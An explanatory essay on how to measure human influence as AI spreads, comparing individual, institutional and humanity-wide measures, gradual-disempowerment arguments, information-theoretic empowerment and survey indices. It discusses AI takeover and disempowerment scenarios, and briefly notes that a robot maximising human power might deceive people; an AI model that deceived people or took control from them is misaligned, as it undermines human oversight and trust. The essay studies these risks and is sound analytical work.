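# Measuring human influence: individuals, institutions and humanity as a whole

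## What human influence is and why the level of measurement matters

Human influence is the extent to which events depend on what people do or would choose. It matters in the study of artificial intelligence because some researchers expect AI systems to take over so much work, and so many decisions, that people will have little influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system ever seizes power. To find out whether this is happening, researchers need to measure human influence, but "human" can mean each person, the people inside an institution, or humanity as a whole.

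A hypothetical delivery firm employs 200 dispatchers, who plan routes and occasionally bend a rule for a customer in trouble. The owner replaces 190 of them with an AI system and uses the savings to expand into five more cities. Those 190 no longer have any say in what the firm does, and the remaining ten mostly approve plans they have no time to read. Customers can now pick a delivery slot at any hour, but they can't talk anyone into an exception. Whether human influence rose or fell depends on whose influence is meant, because the owner gained influence, the dispatchers lost it, and the customers gained some and lost some.

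*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Klarna, a payments company. Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Later the service got much worse for people with unusual problems, and the chief executive conceded that the staff cuts had gone too far and promised to rehire. So even among customers, automation helped one group and harmed another.

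One person's account can also describe a gain in influence at one level and a possible loss at another. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that his own agency has grown with AI because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to manage. He also warns that millions of sensible decisions to delegate could together leave no human really deciding anything. Both can be true, because an individual can gain agency while people collectively lose it.

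### Influence, control and power

The definition of influence includes "would choose" to cover cases like a manager who never overrides a subordinate but whose veto would stick, since what happens still depends on that manager. Influence also needs no intention. Zaaiman (2020), in *Power and Influence*, reviews how social scientists have tried to distinguish power from influence and finds no settled answer but some useful markers. The political theorist Peter Morriss says that influence means affecting something and power means effecting it, or bringing it about. A dead author can therefore still have influence, but power belongs to those who can do what they want. C. W. Cassinelli similarly separates influence from control, which takes a conscious effort to get a certain response.

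Without such a line, the concept is too broad to be interesting. Two pedestrians who swerve to avoid each other have, strictly speaking, influenced each other. People who worry about AI have in mind something more demanding, control, which is influence that an agent can direct towards an outcome it has chosen. Chin and colleagues similarly define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that the goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control the sunrise just because it wants the sun to rise and the sun does.

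Power has two senses that are easy to confuse. Power-to is the ability to do things, and power-over is the ability to make others do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces power-to back to Thomas Hobbes, who defined power as a person's present means of getting some future good. It gives Robert Dahl's formula as a classic statement of power-over: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Philosophers disagree about whether power-over is a kind of power-to, namely the ability to impose one's will, or a separate concept.

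The distinction matters for measurement whichever side is right. The owner of the delivery firm has gained power-to, since the firm now reaches five more cities, but commands 190 fewer people than before. A measure that counted subordinates would show the owner losing power.

There is one more thing that looks like influence and isn't: being well served. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, discuss the political philosopher Brian Barry's way of separating the two. Barry calls the probability of getting what you want without trying *luck*, and the increase in that probability if you do try *decisiveness*:

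$$\text{decisiveness} = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{try}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{don't try})$$

Suppose Ana wants a new bus line that has a 90% chance of coming whatever she does. Her luck is 0.9 and her decisiveness is zero. Ben wants a pedestrian crossing that has a 20% chance if he stays at home and a 70% chance if he campaigns, so his luck is 0.2 and his decisiveness is 0.5. Ana is more likely than Ben to get what she wants, even though she has no influence over it. For Barry, power depends on how much opposition an actor can overcome, across the different things other people might want. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

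Lukes and Haglund themselves dislike this implication. They argue that when outcomes suit the same group year after year, "luck" is a poor name for it, because the group's power may be what keeps producing the match. Owners of capital, for example, constrain politicians without needing to lobby, just by carrying on with business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on the economy. That seems right as a warning about how to apply the distinction between luck and power, but it doesn't refute the distinction. Someone still has to check whether outcomes would follow the group's wishes if those wishes changed.

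The last term is the unit of analysis, the entity whose influence one is measuring, which can be a person, a group, an institution or all humans together. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it, and they use three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity. One entity can gain at another's expense, as when a government uses AI to tighten its hold on the people it governs. But one entity's loss doesn't have to be another's gain. By late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for business access to large language models, so a single failure could take control away from a great many firms at once without giving it to anyone else.

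### The gradual disempowerment argument

The best-known case for worrying about human influence comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By gradual disempowerment they mean the loss of human influence over large social systems as AI replaces people step by step, in contrast to the sudden takeover that much of the AI safety literature discusses. The argument goes roughly like this:

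1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. Firms need workers and customers. States need taxes, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys. Ideas and songs need people who pay attention to them and pass them on.
2. This dependence keeps the systems roughly in line with what people want, even where no one enforces it.
3. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes the dependence, and competition punishes any firm or state that holds out.
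4. The explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, weaken as well.
5. Losses in one domain feed losses in the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change in turn alters how people vote and spend.
6. At some point people no longer have the means to reverse the process.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, summed up the first step in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." In his reading of history, liberal democracy spread through competition, because a country with schooled citizens who had a say in government could outfight and outproduce its rivals. That advantage would disappear if countries no longer needed their citizens.

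The fourth step is less obvious, since elections continue throughout the scenario. Duvenaud argues that politicians will go on promising to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but that competition will leave them without workable ways to do it. Voters will then replace them with others who can't do it either. Election results will matter less and less, even though votes still decide them. The argument holds even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

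Barry's distinction between luck and power clarifies the first two steps. When a state builds schools because it needs literate soldiers, children are lucky, since they benefit without having to act. The same need gives adults power, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to pay. AI would remove both, but not necessarily at the same time. A state might keep funding schools out of habit or decency long after strikes had stopped worrying it, and welfare statistics would then show no decline even though people had lost their power.

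Wiblin raises the objection that if humans own the AI systems, the profits flow to humans, who end up richer and in a sense more empowered than ever. Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution coming, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He grants that he has no decisive account of why humans wouldn't keep collecting some small rent forever.

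The analogy shows that a group can lose its position despite its ownership and connections. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, including the entrepreneurs, so their decline is not evidence that humanity as a whole lost anything, and the paper's conclusion is about humanity as a whole. Wiblin's objection has a similar weakness, because the "humans" in "humans own the AI systems" may be only a few hundred people. Researchers also dispute whether lost influence would go to AI at all or to a small number of people.

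*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption, as if technology developed outside society. This objection concerns the third step. Laws, strikes, shortages or institutional resistance to change could slow the replacement of people or confine it to some sectors. The loss of influence would then be uneven, making it even harder to give a single verdict on "human influence".

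Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans lose their share of influence while their living standards hold steady or improve, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the ability to secure what they need. To illustrate the relative kind with invented numbers, if human income doubled from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grew from 100 to 10,000, people would be twice as rich but their share of income would fall from 100% to 2%.

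Duvenaud expects something like this to come first, with cheap services, luxury apartments and little pressure on anyone. He expects the danger of absolute loss to come later, when the machine economy has grown so much that a basic resource such as land or energy becomes scarce, and the cost of keeping people alive rises faster than some people's incomes. The richest owners might never notice the scarcity, while others could no longer afford food, and both would belong to the same "humanity" whose disempowerment the theory describes.

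### Indicators without an owner

To catch the process early, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking a set of indicators:

- **Economy:** AI's share of GDP, kept apart from the shares of labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** the proportion of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are.
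- **Politics:** the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and propaganda; how far traditional democratic mechanisms still change outcomes.

These measures are worth watching, and a sharp shift in all of them at once would be strong evidence that something was happening. But the proposal doesn't specify whose influence each one should track. In the delivery firm, the fraction of decisions made by AI rises from zero to nearly one. That describes the dispatchers' position well but the owner's badly, at least if the system plans the routes the owner would have wanted. Whether a person gets credit for what an AI delegate does is a separate question.

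The cultural indicator has the same problem. If a million amateurs start making films with AI tools and find an audience, both AI's share of content and the number of people who can reach an audience go up. Complex legislation shuts out ordinary citizens but may well strengthen the lawyers and lobbyists who can read it. The last political indicator comes closest to specifying whose influence it measures, since democratic mechanisms belong to voters. But it covers voters as a group, and a single vote almost never decided a national election even before AI.

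Most later work either leaves this gap open or considers only one level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but acknowledges that the scale does not settle how that influence is distributed among people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts with disempowerment in individuals' everyday use of AI and treats structural disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive. It also suggests a link between the two. If teams of people and AI create work that no longer reflects human values but still outcompete people working alone, small personal losses of influence could change what the economy and culture produce.

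Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They propose examining the groups that make decisions to determine which coalitions of members can settle a question, how large those coalitions have to be, and how many of their members are human. This makes the unit of measurement explicit, which is an improvement, but it doesn't count anyone outside the deciding group, such as the delivery firm's customers.

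Anyone who wants to say whether human influence is falling therefore has to decide and state which unit they are measuring. If that unit includes more than one person, they also need a way to add up people's influence, and it isn't obvious that there is one. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, denied that power is something people hold in larger or smaller amounts. She thought it was a relation between people, and relations can't be added up the way incomes can. It can also be unclear who gained the influence that was lost. When the 190 dispatchers lost their say, some of it may have gone to the owner and some to the AI system. Some may have gone to no one, since Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

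## Choosing whose influence to measure

Whose influence to measure depends on the purpose of the measurement. A workable rule is to choose the person or group whose loss of influence would count as failure for that purpose. A union that wants to protect the 190 dispatchers needs to know how much influence each of them lost, regardless of gains elsewhere in the firm. An auditor who wants to know whether people still run the firm needs to measure influence within it. A government that fears humans are losing the ability to steer civilisation needs a figure for all humans together, compared with AI systems.

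| Purpose | Unit | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting persons | Each affected person | Who lost influence, and how much | What people could do if they acted together |
| Checking an organisation | The institution and the people inside it | Whether those people still determine what it does | The effect on outsiders |
| Detecting loss of the ability to steer civilisation | All humans together | Whether humans could still change course | How influence is divided among them |

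Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose AI systems whose goal is to increase human power. Each person's power depends on how many different goals that person could attain, and the total depends only on these individual figures. Two towns would therefore get the same score if their residents could each attain the same range of goals on their own, even if only one town had a union that could organise a general strike, which no resident could hold alone. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of also calculating every group's power from the goals its members could attain together. Measuring only individuals makes sense for protecting persons, though, since a group can be powerful while some of its members have no say in it.

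Measuring influence at the level of institutions has a different gap, which is that it can miss the people an institution affects. Chin and colleagues describe how, between 2013 and 2019, the Netherlands used AI to flag "high-risk" applicants for welfare funds, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. An accurate audit of how much control officials had over the system could still have missed what happened to those families.

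### Three ways to lose power

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment, which don't all have the same unit.

*Domination* is illegitimate power over someone. Bales doesn't say exactly what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder can disregard the interests of the people subject to it. A basketball coach who sets the training and assigns positions has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent to that power and it helps their careers. On Bales's definition, an ability to control someone can be domination even if the holder never uses it, although his argument concentrates on AI systems that do. A log of everything AI systems did to people would therefore be an incomplete measure of domination, because it would omit what they could have done.

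*Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good day-to-day life, including getting food and shelter and forming relationships. AI systems could incapacitate people without giving anyone orders, for example by using up the resources people live on.

*Disenfranchisement* usually means losing the vote, but Bales uses the word for humanity's loss, to a greater or lesser degree, of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

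Domination and incapacitation happen to particular people, so an AI system could dominate one worker or incapacitate one village and leave everyone else alone. Disenfranchisement, in Bales's sense, can only happen to humanity as a whole. He describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Everyone in that future might live freely and well, but humanity would still have no say in most of what civilisation does. Bales acknowledges that some people would not call this disempowerment.

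In the more troubling reverse case, where one human rules the world by whim, Bales's definition implies that humanity is not disenfranchised, because a human is still shaping civilisation. Bales says that a group of humans could use AI to disempower everyone else, but he sets that possibility aside because his subject is takeover by AI systems. A humanity-level indicator built on his definition would therefore not count one person's rule over everyone else as disenfranchising humanity.

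Suppose eight billion people share all influence over civilisation, so the human share is 100%. One of them then uses obedient AI systems to seize control of everything. The human share is still 100%, at least if the systems' actions count as the dictator's influence. Ten years later, the dictator permanently hands control to the AI systems, and the share drops to zero. The indicator fell only at the handover, even though the coup changed far more for almost everyone alive.

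Heitzig and Potham's measure deliberately gives less weight to people who already have a lot of power, and adding an all-powerful human to the population leaves the total unchanged. A dictator's power would therefore add nothing to their measure, though it would count in full towards the human share. Both results are reasonable, because their measure is about how people are faring and the human share is about whether humans are still in charge. But a steady human share is not evidence that most people have kept their influence, and a fall in it doesn't show how many people lost influence. Anyone who publishes the human share should therefore publish a person-level measure with it.

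### Two errors in moving between levels

Measuring whichever level has good data and then drawing conclusions about the others can go wrong in two standard ways.

The first is the *ecological fallacy*, inferring something about individuals from figures for groups. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, a 1950 paper by the sociologist W. S. Robinson, gave the classic demonstration, using the 1930 US census. About 10% of foreign-born people aged ten and over couldn't read and write, against 3% of those born in the country. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was +0.118. But when Robinson compared the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate people in each state, the correlation was −0.526. States with a higher percentage of immigrants generally had less illiteracy, presumably because immigrants tended to settle where the schools were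 better.

Robinson also worked out how the two correlations are related:

$$r_e = k_1 r - k_2 r_w$$

Here $r_e$ is the correlation between areas, $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, and $r_w$ is the average correlation among individuals living in the same area. The weights $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on how strongly each trait clusters by area. Because the formula subtracts one term, $r_e$ can be negative even when $r$ and $r_w$ are both positive. It also depends on the size of the areas. When Robinson grouped the states into nine large divisions, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy went from −0.526 to −0.619, although the people were the same.

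The same thing could easily happen with influence. In an invented example, 80% of the residents of Northtown let an AI assistant handle their dealings with the council, and only 20% do in Southtown. Each resident has an influence score from 0 to 10:

| | Share using AI | Users' score | Non-users' score | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 80% | 6 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Southtown | 20% | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |

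In both towns, people who use an AI assistant score three points lower than people who don't. Someone who had only the averages might conclude that assistants give people more influence over the council, because assistant use is more common in Northtown, where the council is more responsive.

Most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose are totals for whole economies or societies, so using them to describe individuals would risk this error. The remedy is to collect data on individuals. *Reconstructing the Human Development Index at the Individual Level from Survey Microdata* (2026) offers a possible model. The Human Development Index combines income, education and life expectancy into one figure per country. To calculate it for each person, the study uses the official national life expectancy as a baseline and adjusts it according to how people rate their own health, which earlier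 research had linked to mortality. An influence index could combine national statistics and survey answers in a similar way. However, *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) points out that survey samples and people's reports of how they voted may both be unrepresentative. People's reports of their own influence are probably even harder to trust.

The second error, the *fallacy of composition*, is the opposite one of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) gives an example of the statistical version, which is the reverse of Robinson's problem. A researcher finds that, within each country, people with higher incomes die less often of heart disease. It doesn't follow that richer countries have less heart disease, since their inhabitants might on average eat more fast food and red meat.

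For influence, suppose a council of 100 members can overrule its AI system as long as at least 30 of them understand the system's work. (The numbers are again invented.) Keeping up with that work takes each member five hours a week. If one member stops, she gains five hours for other goals, and the council keeps its power because 99 members still understand the work. Then 79 others do the same. Each of the 80 has gained five hours a week, but only 20 members still understand the work, so the council can no longer overrule the system. Adding up the members' individual gains would give 400 hours a week of new freedom and miss that loss. Boudreaux warns of the same pattern on a larger scale, with millions of sensible decisions to delegate.

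Individual losses can mislead in the same way. Chin and colleagues cite trials in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. This is good evidence that those people became less capable on their own, but not that humanity is losing control, since people also lost the skill of lighting fires with sticks when they could buy matches. Chin and colleagues compare higher-level control to that of a shepherd who manages a flock with a dog instead of commanding each sheep, so measuring that control requires looking at the whole flock.

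### When the levels conflict

Even if influence is measured accurately at every level, a policy can increase it at one level and reduce it at another. A strong central authority is the clearest example. Suppose a world government decided to prevent AI from ever taking over. It could license every large computer, watch for unlicensed ones, and forbid companies, universities and private groups from running their own powerful AI systems. This might well keep humans in charge, but it would also subject people to constant surveillance and prevent groups from pursuing many of their own goals.

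In a hypothetical case, the strict regime might keep the human share at 95% while a typical person can attain three out of ten important goals, and a looser regime might let the share fall to 60% while a typical person can attain seven. No measurement can settle which is better, because the answer depends on how much each level matters.

One argument for the strict regime is that its harms may be easier to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Human rulers die, fall out with their allies and lose wars, so people under harsh governments have often won back influence later. If AI systems held the power, people might not get such opportunities.

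But the argument relies on a history in which rulers needed other people, and a government with automated police and soldiers might be much harder to remove. Concentration also makes the human share more fragile. If one office controls everything, a single bad decision can hand that control to AI systems, and nobody outside the office can stop it. A strict regime that kept courts, elections and a free press would avoid some of this danger, but it would also be less centralised than the one in the example.

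Influence at these levels doesn't have to conflict. Bales points out that people necessarily lose when someone gains illegitimate power over them, but that someone can gain "power-to", the ability to do things, without anyone losing. A researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the cured patients can do more too. Some safeguards against AI takeover could similarly strengthen individuals, groups and humanity together. We can tell these safeguards from ones that strengthen one level by weakening another only by measuring all three levels.

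### Who belongs to the population

Any figure for "humans" also depends on who is counted, and the first difficulty is whether to include children. A newborn has almost no control over anything, so including children lowers the average, and changes in the birth rate can move it. If a population has 80 adults with an influence score of 10 and 20 small children with a score of 0, the average is 8. If the birth rate falls until there are 90 adults and 10 children, the average rises to 9, although adults still score 10 and children still score 0. Leaving children out avoids this problem but ignores people whom AI may affect for longer than anyone else. A better solution is to report age groups separately and compare today's ten-year-olds with earlier ten-year-olds.

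Heitzig and Potham expect population ethics to become a problem when their approach is applied on a very large scale. The problem comes from their formula, which assumes a fixed set of people. If someone used it to compare populations of different sizes, each additional person with less than unlimited power would lower the total. A birth would then count as a loss of human power and a death as a gain, even if nobody else's situation changed.

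Future people are even harder to account for, because they can't do or choose anything yet and so have no influence now. But today's decisions can change how much they will have. Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure includes later moments but gives them less weight the further away they are. If the weight fell by 3% a year, for example, a moment a century from now would have only about 5% of the weight of the present. That may be acceptable for a household robot, but it would be a poor way to detect the permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its future. For that purpose, it makes more sense to assess reversibility separately, by estimating whether people in, say, 2100 could still undo today's decisions.

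Bales raises an odder case, in which humans make a plan and then go extinct, leaving AI systems to carry it out. In a sense, humanity would still be directing civilisation. Most people would want a measure of human influence to be zero by then, so its definition must specify that only living humans count.

Some critics think the line between humans and AI systems is the wrong one to draw. They argue that, from an impartial point of view, a being matters if it is sentient or has interests, and that being made of silicon is no more relevant than being born into a particular class. Few people today regret the aristocracy's decline during the Industrial Revolution, and a fall in humanity's share of influence might be no worse if AI systems turn out to have interests of their own. The critics also compare AI systems to children, whose parents expect them to grow up and pursue their own goals.

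Bales suggests that in a mixed society where AI systems had moral status and far outnumbered humans, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the influence. He adds that this wouldn't make the outcome desirable when people are still deciding whether to create such systems.

The objection may be right about what matters morally, but it doesn't undermine the measure. A statistician can report women's share of seats in a parliament without any theory of what it should be, and people who disagree about quotas can use the same figure. The human share works the same way. Someone who would welcome a gradual handover to AI systems still needs to know whether one is happening, how fast, and whether anyone agreed to it. Critics who prefer to draw the line at sentience could instead calculate the share of influence held by sentient beings, but they would first have to establish which AI systems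 are sentient, which for now is much harder than agreeing on who is human.

Choosing what to count is never entirely neutral, and the word "disempowerment" suggests that something bad has happened. Bales finds it hard to separate whether humanity has been disempowered from whether the change is undesirable. It is safer to publish the figure under a plain name such as "human share". Anyone who calls a fall in that share a loss would then have to explain what was lost and who lost it.

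## Measuring the influence of one person

To measure one person's influence, a researcher holds everyone else's behaviour fixed and works out what that person could change or attain. The evidence can come from a mathematical model of the person's situation, the person's survey answers, or records of how the person uses AI. These sources often give different results, because people can have a lot of influence without feeling it, or feel in charge while an AI system makes all the important decisions.

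### Influence in bits

The standard formal measure comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted something that would work for any animal or machine with senses and a means of acting, without anyone having to write down what it wants. Their solution was to treat the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions going in at one end and what it later senses coming out at the other. Empowerment, in this technical sense, is the capacity of that channel, or the most information it could carry:

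$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $A$ is the action and $S'$ is what the agent senses afterwards. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the action helps predict the result, measured in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions, $p(a)$.

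Suppose a tenant's heating dial has four settings, each of which reliably produces a different temperature. Her empowerment over the heating is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the dial has ten settings but the boiler can only be on or off, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the landlord disconnects the dial, it is zero.

*Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, explains that the calculation covers only how an agent could affect the world. A tenant who never touches her dial still has 2 bits, just as a manager who never uses a veto still has influence.

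People usually act more than once and adjust as they go. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of the measure that covers a series of actions, where each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. The result is never lower than for a plan fixed in advance, because a person who can adjust can still follow any fixed plan. It can also be higher, just as a driver can reach more places when she can see the road than when she is blindfolded.

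Channel capacity is notoriously computationally demanding, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) acknowledges, so researchers usually approximate it. In its original form, it counts only influence that the agent can observe. A whistleblower whose anonymous letter changes a company's policy gets no credit if she never hears about the change. Later versions avoid this by measuring influence on states of the world instead of on the agent's sensations.

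A more serious weakness is that the measure doesn't account for what anyone might want. It assigns 10 bits to a choice among 1,024 ringtones but only 1 bit to a choice between keeping and losing a home.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham object to channel capacity on similar grounds, and their own measure starts from goals. A goal, for them, is any condition of the world that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal $g$, they estimate $C_g$, the person's chance of attaining it, with a discount for delay. If the goal is already attained, $C_g$ is 1. If it is certain but two steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, $C_g$ is 0.81. The estimate depends on how this person would pursue the goal and on how other people and AI systems behave. Individual power is then

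$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ (zeta) is a number above 1 that sets how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2.

Someone who can attain any one of four goals for certain has $\log_2(1+1+1+1) = 2$ bits of power. Someone who can pursue any one of eight goals, but has only a 50% chance of attaining each, has half as many bits despite having twice as many options. Each goal contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so the sum is 2 and the score is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

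The exponent $\zeta$ causes this difference. With $\zeta = 1$, both people would score 2 bits, and with $\zeta = 1.5$, the second would score 1.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham argue for an exponent above 1 because a person who can choose between two certain outcomes seems more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses.

The case for setting the exponent $\zeta$ to exactly 2 rests on symmetry. If a person can bring about any of $k$ outcomes at will, she scores $\log_2 k$. If chance picks one of the $k$ outcomes whatever she does, she scores $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which is the negative of the first score only when $\zeta = 2$. This symmetry is neat, but requiring it is a convention, and scores from studies that use different exponents aren't comparable.

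A more practical reason to use the logarithm is that it lets us add a person's influence across independent areas. If she can attain four goals at work and, independently, two at home, she can attain eight combinations. Taking logarithms makes the total 3 bits, the sum of 2 bits at work and 1 bit at home.

### Why human limitations enter only one of the measures

The two measures treat human error differently. Channel capacity assumes the best possible use of the available actions, even if the person could not find it. Individual power is based on a model of what the person would actually do to pursue each goal, including her habits, mistakes and false beliefs. Economists call such limits *bounded rationality*.

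Long menus show the difference. In this invented example, each option leads reliably to its own result, and a customer is ten times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one:

| Options on the menu | Chance she picks the one she wants | Channel capacity (bits) | Individual power (bits, $\zeta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 83% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 56% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
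| 100 | 9% | 6.6 | −0.2 |

Channel capacity keeps rising as the menu gets longer, but individual power peaks at nine options. With a hundred options, the customer is worse off than with no choice, because what she gets depends mostly on her errors. If an AI assistant then helped her find the right option 90% of the time, her power would rise to 6.3 bits, while her channel capacity would stay at 6.6 bits.

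The same reasoning explains why a request for confirmation can increase someone's power even though it slows them down. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants a robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it is best for the robot to ask for confirmation once, which by their formula raises the person's power from about 0.67 to 0.89 bits. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask.

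Individual power is the better of the two measures for studying what AI does to real people. But it needs a list of possible goals, and the result depends heavily on what goes on that list. If the list treats eight shades of paint as separate goals, choosing among them scores 3 bits, more than choosing among four careers. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. That removes the separate list, but the score then depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

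The preference for reliability can also hide losses. In another invented example, a customer of the delivery firm can make ten kinds of request. When dispatchers answered the phone, each kind had a 70% chance of success. The AI system always grants six kinds and never grants the other four. With $\zeta = 2$, the customer's power rises from $\log_2(10 \times 0.49) = 2.3$ bits to $\log_2 6 = 2.6$ bits, so the firm could claim that automation had empowered its customers. Yet the average chance of success has fallen from 70% to 60%, and with $\zeta = 1$ the score would also have fallen, from 2.8 to 2.6 bits. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore publish a list of the goals people lost alongside the total.

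Deception is another gap. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot following their objective might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people attain more goals. For example, it might mislead people whose mutual distrust stops them from cooperating, and their power would go up despite the deception.

### Asking people how much choice they have

No one can list all of a person's goals and estimate the chance of achieving each, so most large-scale data on individual influence come from surveys. The best-known question is in the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in about a hundred countries since 1981. Respondents rate how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal).

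The question is cheap to ask, and new answers can be compared with decades of past ones. It also lets people decide for themselves which parts of life matter, which no formula does. But it combines choice and control, which AI could push in opposite directions. Someone with a hundred options and little say over the results has a lot of choice but not much control, and a single number can't show that difference.

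A deeper problem is that people often stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers and economists call this *adaptive preferences*. The economist Amartya Sen has long warned that people in severe deprivation may report being satisfied because they have learned to expect little. Similarly, customers who get used to companies that never make exceptions may stop thinking to ask for one. Their answers could then return to where they were before automation, even though their influence had not.

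Formal measures have an advantage here because they count goals a person might have, including ones she has given up. But someone who loses interest in promotion after thinking about what she wants from life hasn't become less powerful, and a survey can't easily tell her apart from someone who has given up hope of getting one.

*Political efficacy* is people's sense that they can understand and affect politics. Surveys divide it into internal efficacy, which is confidence in one's own ability to take part, and external efficacy, which is the belief that the government responds. The American National Election Studies, for example, ask whether respondents agree that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". This is useful for tracking trust in institutions, but "people like me" makes it unclear whether the answers describe the influence of one person or of a group.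 A nurse might truthfully disagree with the statement because nurses have a strong union, even though her own vote or letter would change nothing.

People also use the same scale differently. In a study published in 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues compared how people in China and Mexico answered a question about how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican ones, although Mexicans had recently voted a long-ruling party out of office and the Chinese had no comparable national elections.

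To check the answers, the researchers had respondents rate several fictional people on the same scale. One lacked clean water, couldn't vote and believed that nobody in government cared. Many Chinese respondents rated themselves lower than him. Once the researchers adjusted for how each respondent used the scale, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

These fictional cases, known as anchoring vignettes, could also be used in surveys about AI. A survey might describe a person who can overrule an AI system but never has time to, and have respondents rate that person's control before their own. This would correct for differences in how respondents use the scale. It wouldn't correct the answers of respondents who don't know that the appeal button on a website has no effect.

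### Asking about particular decisions

More specific questions reduce the gap between how much choice people feel they have and how much they actually have. The International Food Policy Research Institute, the US Agency for International Development and an Oxford research centre launched the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index in 2012. It covers five areas: decisions about farming, resources such as land and credit, control over income, leadership in the community, and time. Its ten indicators include whether a woman takes part in decisions about crops, can sell an asset, and is comfortable speaking in public. For some decisions, interviewers also ask whether she feels she could make them herself if she wanted to, so a woman who leaves the choice of crop to her husband doesn't automatically count as powerless.

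The index combines the answers with a counting method that Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed for measuring poverty. It works like this:

1. Set a minimum for each indicator, and record whether the woman reaches it.
2. Give each indicator a weight. In the original index, each of the five areas gets 20%.
3. Add up the weights of the indicators on which she reaches the minimum.
4. Count her as empowered if the total is at least 80%.

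The group's score on the five areas is the share of women who are empowered, plus the share who are disempowered times the average total of those disempowered women. If 40% are empowered and the others average 50%, the score is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. A woman who gains control of her income therefore raises the score even if she stays below the 80% line. This score makes up 90% of the full index, and a comparison between women and men in the same household makes up the other 10%.

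The method's main advantage is that anyone can break down the result to see which areas people lack control over. Its weakness is that the weights let passing in some areas make up for failing in others. A woman who has no control over income, or who works such long hours that she has no free time, still counts as empowered if she passes everything else. Answers to specific questions can also be wrong, and husbands and wives often disagree about who made a decision.

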